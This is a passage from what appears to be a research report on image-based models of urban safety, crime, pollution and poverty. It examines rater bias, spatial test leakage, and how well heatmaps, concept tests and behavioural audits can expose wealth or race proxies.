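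In 2002, Sampson and Raudenbush also tested the objection with a second survey, of 725 community leaders, including business owners, clergy and police, who had responsibilities in these neighbourhoods but lived elsewhere. The share of Black residents predicted how much disorder the leaders perceived, after the analysis controlled for both the camera data and the residents' reports. Residents presumably know what happens at night, so their reports should cover much of what the cameras missed, although those reports are based on six survey questions and are noisy too.

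The pattern extends to perceived crime and to other cities. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026) cites research in Chicago, Seattle and Baltimore that found people perceived more crime where there were more young Black men, even after controlling for measured crime. A network trained on residents' opinions could therefore score well by estimating racial composition, which would help less if the network were trained to count litter.

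### Votes on photographs

Most models of perceived safety learn from Place Pulse 2.0, a public dataset of votes from more than 80,000 people online. They looked at pairs of street photographs and answered questions such as which place looked safer, wealthier or more depressing. The dataset contains more than 1.2 million comparisons of 110,988 images from 56 cities, according to *Do You Know Your Neighborhood?* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). TrueSkill, a rating system for players of competitive games, turns the votes into scores. It treats each comparison as a match, and an image gains more from beating a highly rated image than a low-rated one.

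Each comparison involves two images and there are six questions, so an even spread of votes would give each image only three or four comparisons per question. An ordinary street could easily get a bad score by chance, which limits how well any model can predict the scores. Zhuo trained networks on 27,784 of the images, all from American cities, and their predictions correlated with the scores at 0.52 for safety, 0.43 for wealth and at most 0.30 for "boring".

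Most people who rate street images for safety have never visited the street shown, so they judge it only by its appearance, including the condition of the houses, the shop signs and anyone on the pavement. If they tend to think that high-rise estates are dangerous, that belief becomes part of the labels, and a network that predicts the labels more accurately will reproduce it more faithfully. Combining thousands of predictions into a district score largely averages out random errors, but it doesn't remove assumptions that most raters share.

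Perceived wealth is an obvious possible explanation for differences in perceived safety. Qiu and colleagues trained a model on Place Pulse's "wealthier" votes, and it sorted images into impoverished, middle and affluent with 82% accuracy, measured against voters' impressions rather than residents' incomes. The images also have safety scores, so a researcher could test how much of the variation in perceived safety remains among streets that voters considered equally wealthy.

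### Stockholm's safe-looking centre

Abraham and colleagues avoided the problem of distant voters by asking local people. They recruited 2,371 members of a Stockholm citizens' panel, sampled to represent each of six planning regions, and showed each member ten random pairs of local street images. Half chose the environment that felt safer and half chose the one that felt more unsafe, in case the wording affected the answers. The team used these votes to train a network, which then scored about a million Street View images of the city. They averaged the scores within small administrative areas and compared the averages for 387 of these areas with police records of outdoor crime.

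Perceived safety and recorded crime often don't match on the map. Much of the inner city looks safe but has high rates of recorded crime. Several poorer northern districts, including Husby and Akalla, look unsafe but belong to an area with significant clusters of low street theft and vandalism. Abraham and colleagues suggest that under-reporting could explain some of the low vandalism figures, but it is a less convincing explanation for the high recorded crime in the centre.

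In their regression, areas with more violence, street theft, vandalism or total crime had lower perceived safety scores after the team controlled for average income, land use and planning region (p-values from 0.016 to 0.048). So the score seems to contain some information about crime beyond income. Higher income also predicted a higher score, with stronger evidence (p < 0.001).

The crime result is fragile. Abraham and colleagues chose their control variables partly by dropping those that were not statistically significant, which tends to make the remaining p-values too small. They considered the shares of foreign-born and unemployed residents as controls, but the final models include neither, so the regression can't show whether participants' choices followed an area's ethnic make-up rather than its income or buildings.

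The earlier *Perception bias* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) used a pre-trained scene-understanding algorithm and found a similar mismatch. According to Abraham and colleagues' summary, places that looked safer generally had less crime, but areas with heavy daytime traffic often looked more dangerous than their low crime rates justified, and areas that were busy at night looked safer than they were. Street View cars take their photographs in daylight, so a network that relies on them has no images of the same streets late at night, when much of the violence may happen.

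Abraham and colleagues cite research in which the link between perceived safety and some types of crime reversed between street segments and larger areas. For example, a street of bars may look safer than the next street but have more robberies, while the district around both looks less safe and has more crime than the average district.

Whether this is an error depends on how the city uses the map. Between 2020 and 2025, Stockholm aimed to halve the share of people who feel unsafe, and residents' impressions are the right label for that goal. As a guide to where thefts happen, the same map would overstate the risk in the northern suburbs and understate it in the centre.

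### What networks and language models bring with them

Few of these networks are trained from scratch. Zhuo's was first trained on Places, a large collection of images labelled by type of scene, such as kitchen or car park. In *Digital divides in scene recognition*, Greene, Josyula and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks trained on Places work equally well for rich and poor homes. They gathered nearly one million images, mostly from Airbnb listings, and made sure none showed people.

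The clearest results come from about 1,200 photographs that families in 54 countries took of their bedrooms, kitchens, bathrooms and living rooms. One standard network named the scene correctly 33% of the time, compared with 55% on the usual test images. Across the study's six networks, accuracy and confidence both rose with family income. The networks also gave labels such as "slum", "ruin" or "jail cell" more often to poorer homes. For 27% of the photographs, a network's top five guesses included at least one such label. GPT-4V, a vision-language model from 2023, named 91% of the rooms correctly in the most developed countries and 43% in the least developed.

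Within the United States the differences were smaller. In a sample of about 1,000 labelled images, GPT-4V's accuracy ranged from 80% in lower-income counties to 91% in higher-income ones. Greene and colleagues measured the older networks' confidence on nearly 800,000 unlabelled American listings. Confidence was lower in counties with lower incomes and more residents of colour, but the demographic variables together explained less than 1% of the variation. The share of residents of colour had no significant effect on offensive labels. Airbnb hosts try to make their homes look attractive, so the listings may well understate the gap.

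Greene and colleagues' results come from photographs of rooms, and a network that is inaccurate on a poor family's kitchen may still be accurate on the street outside. Retraining on street images also changes what the network has learned. The results are a reason to check a safety model's accuracy in poor districts, but they don't show that it is lower there.

Vision-language models bring another kind of prior information, because their training data includes text about the places they rate. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* uses neighbourhood names in a safety-rating task to test whether a language model trained on online text misrepresents places in the ways researchers have documented in people.

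The effect of a district's name on a model's rating can be tested by changing the name and keeping everything else the same. Suppose a model rates one street photograph twice, first with the name of a mostly White district and then with the name of a mostly Black one. If the rating falls consistently over many such pairs, the model has used the name. But a name can also carry accurate information about crime, so the fall is evidence of racial stigma only if the two districts have similar crime rates. An agency can leave the name and coordinates out of the prompt, although a model that recognises a landmark or reads a street sign may still be able to infer them.

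### Predicting crime from the street

Zhuo also trained networks to predict crime itself, in an unfinished chapter with Keith Chen and Emily Owens. They collected 622,353 Street View images from 18 large American cities, one for each census block, and had located crime records for 17 of the cities. The label is an index of the crimes recorded in 2019 within 100, 200 or 300 metres of the photograph. The index weights each type of crime by its estimated cost to society, so one aggravated assault counts as much as about 41 thefts.

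Each city had its own network. At 300 metres, the correlation between predicted and actual crime ranged from 0.35 in Austin to 0.84 in Seattle. Zhuo then compared the networks' predictions with a regression on census data, including income, education, home ownership, age, race and language. The table shows the R² of both for all the cities combined. The last column, calculated from geometry, shows how much of a circle's area overlaps with another circle centred 100 metres away, roughly the length of a short city block.

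| Radius | Images | Census data | Both | Overlap of neighbouring circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 39% |
| 200 m | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 69% |
| 300 m | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 79% |

Taken at face value, this is the best result for images in this section. Adding the images to the census data raised R² by between 0.43 and 0.47, so the networks did much more than estimate poverty and race. The result is also far better than the earlier London study's result for crime, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.32.

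The overlap is a serious problem, however. Zhuo put 60% of the images in the training set and 20% in the test set, and describes no step to keep neighbouring blocks together. A test image would usually have training images close by, and at a 300-metre radius their labels would include most of the same crimes, so the test has the same weakness as the random splits in the pollution studies. R² rises with the radius, which may be because the overlap also grows, or because larger circles contain more crimes and so have less random variation. Spatially blocked validation would show how high R² is without the overlap.

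The census baseline is also weak. Its figures are for block groups, so blocks in the same group have the same values even when their crime counts differ. The index adds up crimes without dividing by the number of people present, so the image model may be predicting how busy a place is, much as satellite wealth maps partly predict how built-up a place is. Data on foot traffic and land use would make a fairer baseline.

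The most important baseline missing from Zhuo's comparison is past crime. Crime tends to recur in the same places, and a police department already has last year's crime map. An image model is useful to that department only if it improves on the map, for instance by identifying streets where crime is about to rise. Zhuo concludes that the built environment is the "dominant factor" in crime patterns, but accurate predictions alone cannot establish that.

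### When disorder is a cause

Defenders of these models can reply that disorder is more than a proxy. Sampson and Raudenbush (2001), in *Disorder in Urban Neighborhoods*, describe the "broken windows" thesis that graffiti and street drinking encourage serious crime because potential offenders take them as a sign that residents don't care. If this is right, a network that predicts more crime on a littered street is responding to a cause of crime that the city can address.

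Some experiments suggest that repairing neglected property can reduce crime. Zhuo cites a randomised trial in Philadelphia by Branas and colleagues (2018), in which cleaning up vacant lots reduced both violence and fear. Because the lots were chosen at random, differences in residents' race or income can't easily explain the result. South and colleagues (2023), also in Philadelphia, found that work on abandoned houses led to substantially fewer gun assaults nearby, but they found no clear change in how safe residents felt. Actual safety can apparently change without perceived safety changing too, which is another reason to label them separately.

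Studies without randomisation are harder to interpret, because the police respond to investment too. In another chapter, Zhuo, Chen and Owens compared low-income neighbourhoods that qualified for more generous housing tax credits with similar neighbourhoods that were eligible but not selected. Violent crime fell in the selected neighbourhoods, and a network trained on Place Pulse rated their streets as safer. But police patrols also rose by 13.5%, enough to explain the whole fall in violent crime, which a researcher with only the photographs and crime figures might have attributed to the buildings.

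Even if disorder causes crime, a model may give it the wrong weight. Suppose clearing the litter from a street would cut crime by 5%, but littered streets have 30% more crime than clean ones because they are also poorer. A network trained on recorded crime will tend to learn an effect closer to 30%. Zhuo's networks predict more crime when software adds rubbish to a photograph, but this does not show what a real clean-up would achieve.

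A clean-up trial could measure how removing litter affects both actual crime and the crime a model predicts from street photographs. Researchers would run the model on photographs taken before and after the work, in the cleaned streets and in a randomly chosen comparison group, and log patrol hours in each. They would also ask residents whether they had been victims of crime, since police records depend on reporting. If predicted and actual crime fell by about the same amount, the weight the model gives disorder would roughly match its causal effect on crime. If predicted crime fell much more, that would suggest the model had been using litter as a proxy for poverty or something else that the clean-up left unchanged.

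Sampson and Raudenbush's Chicago study offers a design for testing whether a network's predictions vary with a street's racial composition, with those predictions taking the place of residents' perceptions. Researchers would match streets on disorder counted from video, on poverty and on crime reported in victim surveys, then check whether the predictions still rose with the share of Black residents. If they did, the network would be picking up racial composition or something correlated with it, such as a style of housing. Matching on police records instead could hide the problem, because heavier patrols lead to more recorded crime, which would make the higher predictions look justified.

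## What heatmaps and other explanations can detect

To find out what an image model relies on, researchers usually begin with an explanation audit, because it needs only the trained model and some photographs. A heatmap takes about a second to produce, compared with months for a clean-up trial. The common methods are class activation maps, gradient attribution, feature scores and concept tests. A wealth proxy would look different in the output of each.

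### How the four methods work

A convolutional network, the kind of image model in most of the studies so far, converts a photograph into a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each feature map has high values wherever one learned pattern appears, and a class activation map combines them into a single heatmap. The original version works only on networks with a particular kind of final layer, according to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025). Most researchers now use Grad-CAM, which works on any convolutional network. It first gives each feature map *k* a weight, using a formula that *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, sets out:

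weight of map *k* = (1/*Z*) × Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *y* is the model's output, *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the value of the feature map at position (*i*, *j*), and the sum runs over all *Z* positions. The weight is the average rate at which the output would rise if the pattern became slightly stronger. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the grid to cover the photograph.

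Setting negative totals to zero in a heatmap can hide a wealth proxy. In a pollution model that associates wealth with clean air, the heatmap would highlight a boarded-up house that raised the pollution estimate but not a well-kept garden that lowered it, so the model would appear to have ignored the garden. An auditor would have to run the method again with the sign of the output reversed to see the garden.

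Gradient attribution works on single pixels. The simplest version colours each pixel by the size of ∂*y*/∂*x*, which is how fast the output changes as that pixel changes. These maps are noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the photograph with random noise added. Integrated gradients, another variant, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image *b*, usually plain black, to the photograph *x*:

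attribution of pixel *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*y*/∂*x*ᵢ d*t*, with each gradient taken at *b* + *t*(*x* − *b*)

A wealth proxy would probably appear in the heatmap as speckles on window frames, railings and parked cars. The result also depends on the baseline image, because each pixel's attribution is multiplied by its difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, very dark tarmac gets almost no attribution, however much the model relies on it.

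Feature scores suit models with a list of inputs, such as the number of cars or the share of sky. SHAP, the best known, reveals the inputs to the model one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the prediction when each input appears. For a linear model with weights *b*, this comes to

score of feature *j* = *b*ⱼ × (value of *j* − average of *j*)

In the invented traffic example at the start of the report, the regression had a weight of −0.37 on wealth and 0.55 on the vehicle count. A street one standard deviation poorer and busier than average would get +0.37 for wealth and +0.55 for vehicles, so an auditor would easily spot the proxy, but only because one of the inputs is labelled wealth. If the model instead inferred wealth from ten equally informative details, such as paintwork and car models, each would score about 0.04, and the vehicle count would score about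 15 times as much as any of them.

A model's inputs may also have no descriptive names. *SatBLIP* (2026) applied SHAP to a model that predicts social vulnerability from descriptions of satellite images. The ten highest-scoring inputs were abstract dimensions of a text encoder, which the paper describes as "not directly interpretable". If one of them tracked income, a SHAP chart would identify it only by number.

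Concept tests let the auditor supply the name. In TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), the auditor collects example pictures of a concept, say expensive housing, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets using the network's internal features, and the direction *v* that best separates them becomes the concept vector. Obadic, Levering and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes*, give the next step, which computes a sensitivity for each test image:

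*S* = ∇*h* · *v*

*S* is the rate at which the output *h* rises as the internal features move in the direction of *v*. The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive *S*. If a pollution model treated expensive housing as a sign of clean air, its TCAV score for expensive housing would be close to 0.

If the linear classifier succeeds, the model encodes the concept. The TCAV score is evidence that the model uses the concept, but weaker evidence than an edited photograph would give, because the test changes internal features in ways that may not match any real change in a street. If the pictures of expensive houses also contain more trees than the random pictures, the concept vector *v* will point partly towards trees.

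### What a highlighted road means

Even an accurate heatmap doesn't show whether a highlighted feature is a source of pollution or a proxy for wealth. Suel and colleagues' pollution heatmaps highlighted roads, which carry traffic and are also a sign of infrastructure. A network that had learned either association would highlight the same pixels. Distinguishing the two requires information about how roads, traffic and wealth are related in the city, which the heatmap doesn't contain.

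People tend to judge a heatmap by whether it looks sensible. *Modeling Urban Food Insecurity with Google Street View Images* (2025) sorts its Grad-CAM maps into good and bad examples. The good ones highlight a well-maintained modern house and what seems to be a grocery shop. The bad ones highlight a stretch of road in front of a smart-looking apartment block, and some sky with telephone poles. A grocery shop may well affect whether people nearby can get food, but a well-kept house is a sign of money, so one of the good maps shows a proxy. The telephone poles may also be a proxy rather than an error. In the Utah health study, overhead wires were much rarer in richer areas, so a network trained to find food insecurity could learn to use them.

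A test in Tanzania gives another reason to distrust this kind of judgement. In *Towards Explaining Satellite Based Poverty Predictions with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sarmadi, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues (2023) asked 102 development researchers with field experience in Africa to sort sharp satellite images of 608 survey sites into five wealth levels. By the counts in the paper, their median ratings matched the survey for 22% of sites, compared with 20% expected from guessing. A network using much blurrier images got nearly half right. If experts can barely recognise wealth in satellite images, their views on which pixels should matter are a weak check on a satellite model. Street photographs may be easier for people to judge.

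### Models with a planted flaw

To test whether explanations reveal a model's flaws, researchers need models with known flaws. For *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five age bands, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and dog photographs into ten breeds. In some training sets, they marked the images of a single class with a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. A network could then use the tag to identify, for example, the hands of children before puberty.

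The researchers confirmed the flaw with a behavioural audit, in which they added the signal to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of these images switched to the marked class. They counted a network as sound only if fewer than 10% switched for every signal.

Adebayo and colleagues tested four gradient methods, using three measures based on how similar two maps look. By their rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is high.

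- *Known-signal detection* compares the flawed model's map of a marked image with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- *Cause for concern* compares the flawed and sound models' maps of ordinary, unmarked images. A high value is bad, because someone who doesn't know about the signal would see nothing unusual.
- *False alarm* compares the two models' maps of marked images. A high value is bad here too, because the sound model would look guilty.

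The table shows the range across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

| Measure | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well when it was in the picture, but they hardly highlighted the blur. They also highlighted the tag in models that didn't use it, where their similarity to the ideal map of the tag ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 across the three tasks. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network, was the best at finding the tag but also among the most prone to false alarms. These methods may highlight the tag because of its sharp edges, whatever the model has learned. Parked cars have sharp edges too, so an auditor who suspects that a model uses expensive cars could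 see them highlighted even if it doesn't.

TCAV gave fewer false alarms. When the researchers supplied pictures of the tag, the stripes and the blur as concepts, it detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When they tested only concepts that a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and the finger joints, its results for the flawed and sound models were statistically indistinguishable. They also tried a method that cuts images into segments and derives concepts from them, so the auditor need not guess which to test. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of examples and failed for the stripes and the blur.

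Another method ranks training images by how much they influenced a prediction. With a flawed model and a marked test image, more of the top-ranked images came from the right class than with a sound model, so the flawed model scored better on the usual quality measure for such rankings.

In the last part of the study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, but not the other. The table gives the median answers.

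| Group | Model | No explanation | SmoothGrad | TCAV | Influential training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | Sound | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No warning | Flawed | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Warned | Sound | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Warned | Flawed | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the flawed model. SmoothGrad and TCAV seem to have caused some unease, but they lowered the median rating only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. With a warning, only TCAV brought the median below 3, and only for visible signals.

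It is unclear how far this applies to street images. The tests used X-rays and pictures of dogs, and each planted signal marked a single class, while wealth is only loosely correlated with an outcome such as pollution. The networks were a small six-layer model and ResNet-50, which dates from 2015. Their age matters less here because Suel and colleagues' pollution networks belong to the same family.

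The results can be read more hopefully for city models, because anyone auditing one would suspect wealth from the start, which puts the auditor in the position of the warned group with TCAV. It is less clear whether wealth counts as a visible signal. An expensive car does, as the tag did, but the general upkeep of a street may be closer to the blur.

### A classifier that reads heatmaps better than people do

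Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute part of this. They argue that the similarity measures are hard to interpret, using a simulated explainer that produced pure noise. It scored 0.965 on known-signal detection, against 1.000 for a perfect explainer, and the two scored almost the same on cause for concern. This criticism weakens the evidence from the maps' scores but doesn't affect the experiment with people.

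Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reader with a second classifier. They used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes and planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in the images. For each of these signals, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could classify each of the remaining 60 models as flawed or sound from a single explanation. Guessing would be right half the time.

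| Explanation | Flat shapes | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72%–83% | 99%–100% |
| Influential training images | 80%–89% | 68%–87% |
| Concept extraction | 71%–74% | 57%–72% |

For the 3D shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on images from unrelated classes that did not contain the signal. A person would see nothing wrong with those heatmaps, so explanations can contain a good deal of information about a flaw that nobody notices. The concept method came last in most of these tests, although concepts had helped people most. Cardozo and colleagues used a different concept method, and a classifier may be able to use information that a person can't.

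The signal was unknown only in a limited sense, because the classifier was trained on 140 models already labelled as flawed or sound for that exact signal. To copy the method, a city would need dozens of pollution models known to use wealth and dozens known not to. It could perhaps make the second group by resampling the training data until wealth and pollution no longer correlated, but it would still need a behavioural test to confirm that the two groups differed. Real streets are also much more varied than computer-generated shapes.

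### Newer tools and the need to name the cue

More recent methods search inside the network for cues, or remove parts of the image. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang (2025) tested vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, by removing one patch at a time. This revealed spurious cues in ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and Kang also applied the method to images of breast masses. Networks with the same design but different training could differ substantially in their reliance on such cues, so an audit of a model may not hold after retraining.

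*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) finds spurious cues in a vision transformer without human labelling. The method traces how concepts inside the network feed into one another, then looks for those the model relies on even though they rarely occur with the target class in an unbiased setting. The paper's examples are freight cars and hummingbirds. This definition would probably not count wealth as spurious, because wealth does correlate with health and, in many cities, with clean air.

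Sparse autoencoders, which researchers first developed for language models, are the most prominent new tool. They rewrite a network's dense internal features *e* as a much longer list *z* in which nearly every entry is zero:

*z* = *S*(*W*₁*e* + *b*₁), and *e* ≈ *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

*S* sets most entries to zero, and training chooses the weights *W* and constants *b* so that the second formula recovers *e* as closely as possible. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each should represent one recognisable thing. Ideally, an auditor could find an entry for expensive housing and set it to zero.

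*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) does something like this for known cues. It splits the training images by whether the cue is present, finds the entries that are more active in images with the cue, and sets those entries to zero. The auditor therefore has to name the cue and label it in the data first, as with TCAV.

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) tested the method on AlphaEarth and Tessera, two public satellite datasets that describe every 10-metre patch of land with 64 or 128 numbers. Researchers in development economics and other fields now use these datasets instead of raw images. The main autoencoders had 1,024 entries, of which about 16 were active for a given patch. The study compared the entries with existing maps of 20 groups of concepts, such as water and cropland. Each original AlphaEarth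 number matched a median of 12 groups, while 88% of the autoencoder entries matched at most one.

Most entries matched no group at all. Benson and colleagues also trained a version in which *W*₂ stayed random, so that it couldn't learn meaningful entries, and it matched equally few groups. The low count therefore comes from the sparsity and doesn't show that the entries mean anything. The fully trained versions did explain the AlphaEarth data better than the random one, leaving only an eighth as much variation unexplained. The team tried using the entries to find subtypes of land cover and to flag places unlike the training data, and concluded that neither use is reliable enough yet.

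### Why street photographs are a hard case

Wealth shows in the paint, paving, cars, trees and wires of a street photograph, whereas a hospital tag sits in one corner of an X-ray. The effect of wealth on a prediction may therefore be spread over the whole image, with no single region standing out. No one has run the planted-signal experiment with wealth in street images, but the results for blur suggest that spread-out cues are harder to find than compact ones.

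Models could also pick up cues that aren't part of the street, such as the age of the image. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Street View for Whom?*, compared the age of the latest Google Street View images with census data in Atlanta, Chicago, Detroit and Seattle. In Seattle, image age correlated at 0.34 with home values, 0.28 with income and −0.28 with the share of non-White residents, so richer areas tended to have older images. Chicago was similar for home values and income, but in Detroit most of the correlations were close to zero. Wang and colleagues call the pattern "digital redlining", which is an odd name because denser and less White districts are photographed more often. When they analysed all the factors together, only income lost its statistical significance, so image age seems to follow density and housing more than income itself.

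Coverage is uneven too. *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy in Global Street View Data* (Alpherts, Ghebreab and Van Noord, 2025) compares the images available in 28 cities with what even coverage of every road would produce. In Los Angeles, a suburban street in Beverly Hills might have 12 to 14 images and a similar street in Compton only 4 or 5. Training on every available image would give the Beverly Hills street about three times the weight. In Johannesburg, a map of household income matched the actual coverage about as well as even coverage did, so the comparison doesn't settle whether income explains the actual coverage.

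Alpherts and colleagues' interviews in Amsterdam show how cameras can differ between districts. The city aims to photograph every neighbourhood equally, but since 2023 it has split the work between three contractors, each covering a different part of the city. Their cameras have 100, 48 and 72 megapixels. One contractor drives from August to October, another from April to September, and the third from spring until summer. The researchers warn that models could overfit to differences in resolution, but they didn't test this. If one contractor's area were richer than the others, image sharpness would become a proxy for income, as would seasonal features such as bare trees in April.

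Experiments on other kinds of photograph make this plausible. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed ImageNet pictures with 22 different settings, assigned each class of object its own setting, and varied the strength of that link. The differences are largely invisible to people. As the link grew stronger, networks relied more on compression traces and did worse on the original test pictures, but better on test pictures with the same link. Testing a model on held-out streets from the same camera survey would resemble the second test, so an agency could see a good score from a model that relies on a shortcut.

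Street models may exploit image age, season or camera, but this is still an inference, and there is a good argument against it. Image age has a correlation of 0.34 with home values, so it accounts for about 12% of their variation, and the images also show the houses themselves. A network that can see such good evidence of wealth may gain little from the date. If these traces do matter, a heatmap is unlikely to reveal them, because a camera affects every pixel.

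Stojnić and colleagues found that random blurring, colour changes and greyscale conversion during training made networks much less sensitive to camera traces. The same training could make pollution models less accurate, because the Accra network seems to have used haze and reddish light to detect real particles.

### What explanations found in poverty models

Explanation studies of satellite wealth models mostly point to buildings and roads, which fits the reliance on built-up land described earlier. Sarmadi and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to explain such a model, a network that predicted wealth in Tanzania from imagery with 10-metre pixels. Their Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted buildings only some of the time. For one survey site whose published coordinates had been shifted into the sea, Grad-CAM highlighted several patches of open water. The team found none of the heatmap methods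 very convincing.

They learned more by altering the images. When they cut each image into tiles and shuffled them, accuracy held up until the tiles were smaller than about 100 metres, or 600 metres when the network saw a wider area. Filtering showed that details 20 to 30 metres across mattered most. The network seems to respond to the number of small man-made features, such as buildings and stretches of road, and much less to how they are arranged across the wider area.

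That seems to conflict with an earlier study by Ayush and colleagues, which Sarmadi and colleagues discuss. Ayush's team counted objects in sharper satellite images, predicted wealth from the counts and used SHAP to rank the object types by importance. Trucks ranked first by a wide margin. Yet the Tanzanian network predicted wealth competitively from images in which a truck is smaller than one or two pixels. Both results can be right, because SHAP ranks only the features that researchers supply. Trucks may have ranked first partly because the list had no better measure of how built-up a place was.

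In France, Abitbol and Karsai matched Grad-CAM maps of an income model with land-use maps of five cities. According to Obadic and colleagues' summary, motorways and railways were consistently associated with lower predicted income, while housing was associated with high or low income depending on the city and the district. Averaging such maps over a country would hide this variation.

Obadic and colleagues applied TCAV to two models that use aerial photographs, one predicting household income in Paris and the other liveability in 13 Dutch cities. They tested seven concepts taken from land-cover maps, including water, vegetation, hard surfaces and three densities of housing. In Paris, vegetation was associated with high predicted income, and hard surfaces and medium-density housing with low to middle income. Shifting the model's internal features towards vegetation raised predicted income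 most in areas that were already rich. This result describes the model's behaviour and doesn't show that planting trees would raise residents' incomes, although the paper presents it as an insight for urban planning. The seven concepts didn't include the quality or price of housing, so the test couldn't detect a model that relied on either.

In the undergraduate thesis *Seeing What We Can't*, O'Brien (2023) looked for hidden bias in a model of household consumption in Ethiopia, Malawi and Nigeria. Roads, urban infrastructure and coastlines had the most influence on the model's predictions. Ethiopia and Malawi have no sea coast, so the model could mainly be using coastlines to recognise southern Nigeria or the shore of Lake Malawi. If so, it would be predicting the typical consumption of each region, which would not help in choosing between villages there.

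None of these findings appears to have changed a public decision. Sarmadi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that satellite poverty predictions had yet to inform policy, and a year later Obadic and colleagues said that decision-makers rarely used such models. Both papers suggest the lack of explanations is one reason.

No one seems to have repaired a poverty model after an explanation exposed a proxy. Obadic and colleagues changed how they trained their networks, but their aim was to make the concepts easier to read. In Paris, this also raised R² from 0.55 to 0.65. Park and colleagues came closest to a repair when they used attention maps to choose which parts of an image to blur, but this barely improved accuracy in Phnom Penh.

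## Tests that remove, replace or edit the image

Behavioural audits avoid the need to interpret heatmaps or concepts. The table lists the six kinds that matter most for models of cities.

| Audit | What the tester does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Non-image baseline | Predicts the same places from neighbouring values or public records | Whether the image adds to data a city already has |
| Spatially blocked validation | Keeps whole areas out of training | Whether the score depends on near neighbours |
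| Accuracy within groups | Scores the model only among places with similar incomes or racial make-up | Whether the model can rank places that differ little in wealth or race |
| Transfer | Runs the model in another city | Whether the patterns it learned hold there |
| Image replacement | Swaps in a photograph of another place | Whether the prediction depends on the photograph at all |
| Local edit | Changes one thing in the photograph | Whether the prediction depends on that thing |

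Only a local edit can single out a wealth cue, and it is also the hardest to do properly.

### Three scores and what they leave open

Suppose, as an invented example, that income data alone predict a city's air pollution with an R² of 0.55. Street images alone reach 0.50, and the two together reach 0.57. The images add only 0.02 to the income data. The share of the variation that either source could explain is

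0.55 + 0.50 − 0.57 = 0.48

so the income data already cover 96% of what the images explain (0.48 ÷ 0.50). For a city with good income data, the images are redundant.

In the same example, income leaves 0.45 of the variation unexplained, and the images account for 0.02 of that, or 4%. If the relationships are linear, the correlation between the model's predictions and the true values would be about 0.2 among places with equal incomes, too weak to help much in choosing among equally poor districts. Real audits usually compare broader groups. Aiken and colleagues compared urban and rural places, and accuracy fell much less there than in this example.

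These scores don't show that the image model *uses* income, because at least two different models could have produced them. One bases its predictions on the condition of house fronts, which is close to estimating income. The other counts lorries, which are a real source of pollution. If lorries drive mostly in the city's poorer districts, its predictions could correlate with income just as strongly.

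| | Model that relies on house fronts | Model that counts lorries |
|---|---|---|
| R² of images alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| R² of images and income data | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Prediction after repainting the house fronts | Changes | Stays the same |
| Prediction after removing the lorries | Stays the same | Changes |

A larger contribution from the images wouldn't rule out socioeconomic proxies either. If the images and income data together reached 0.75, the images would contain a lot of information that the income data lack, but the model could still be using house fronts for part of its prediction.

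Finding income in a model's internal features proves even less. Suppose a network reduces each photograph to two numbers, *h* for the condition of the housing and *l* for the number of lorries, and then predicts

pollution = 0 × *h* + 1 × *l*

The network encodes income, because a researcher could recover it from *h*. But *h* has a weight of zero, so its value doesn't affect the prediction.

Nobody can read that weight directly from a real network, so the tester has to change only the wealth cue in a photograph *x* and run the model *f* on both versions.

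effect of the cue = *f*(edited *x*) − *f*(*x*)

Researchers can't get this number from ordinary photographs, because the wealth cue varies with traffic, trees and everything else that differs between rich and poor streets.

### Keeping whole areas out of training

A model may also score well by recognising a place it has effectively seen in training. *City landscape in sight* (2026), a study of how people rate the views from windows in property listings, checked for this by dividing its map into hexagons. When the researchers split the images at random, an average of 46.5 hexagons had images in both the training set and the test set. Assigning each whole hexagon to one set or the other reduced this overlap to zero.

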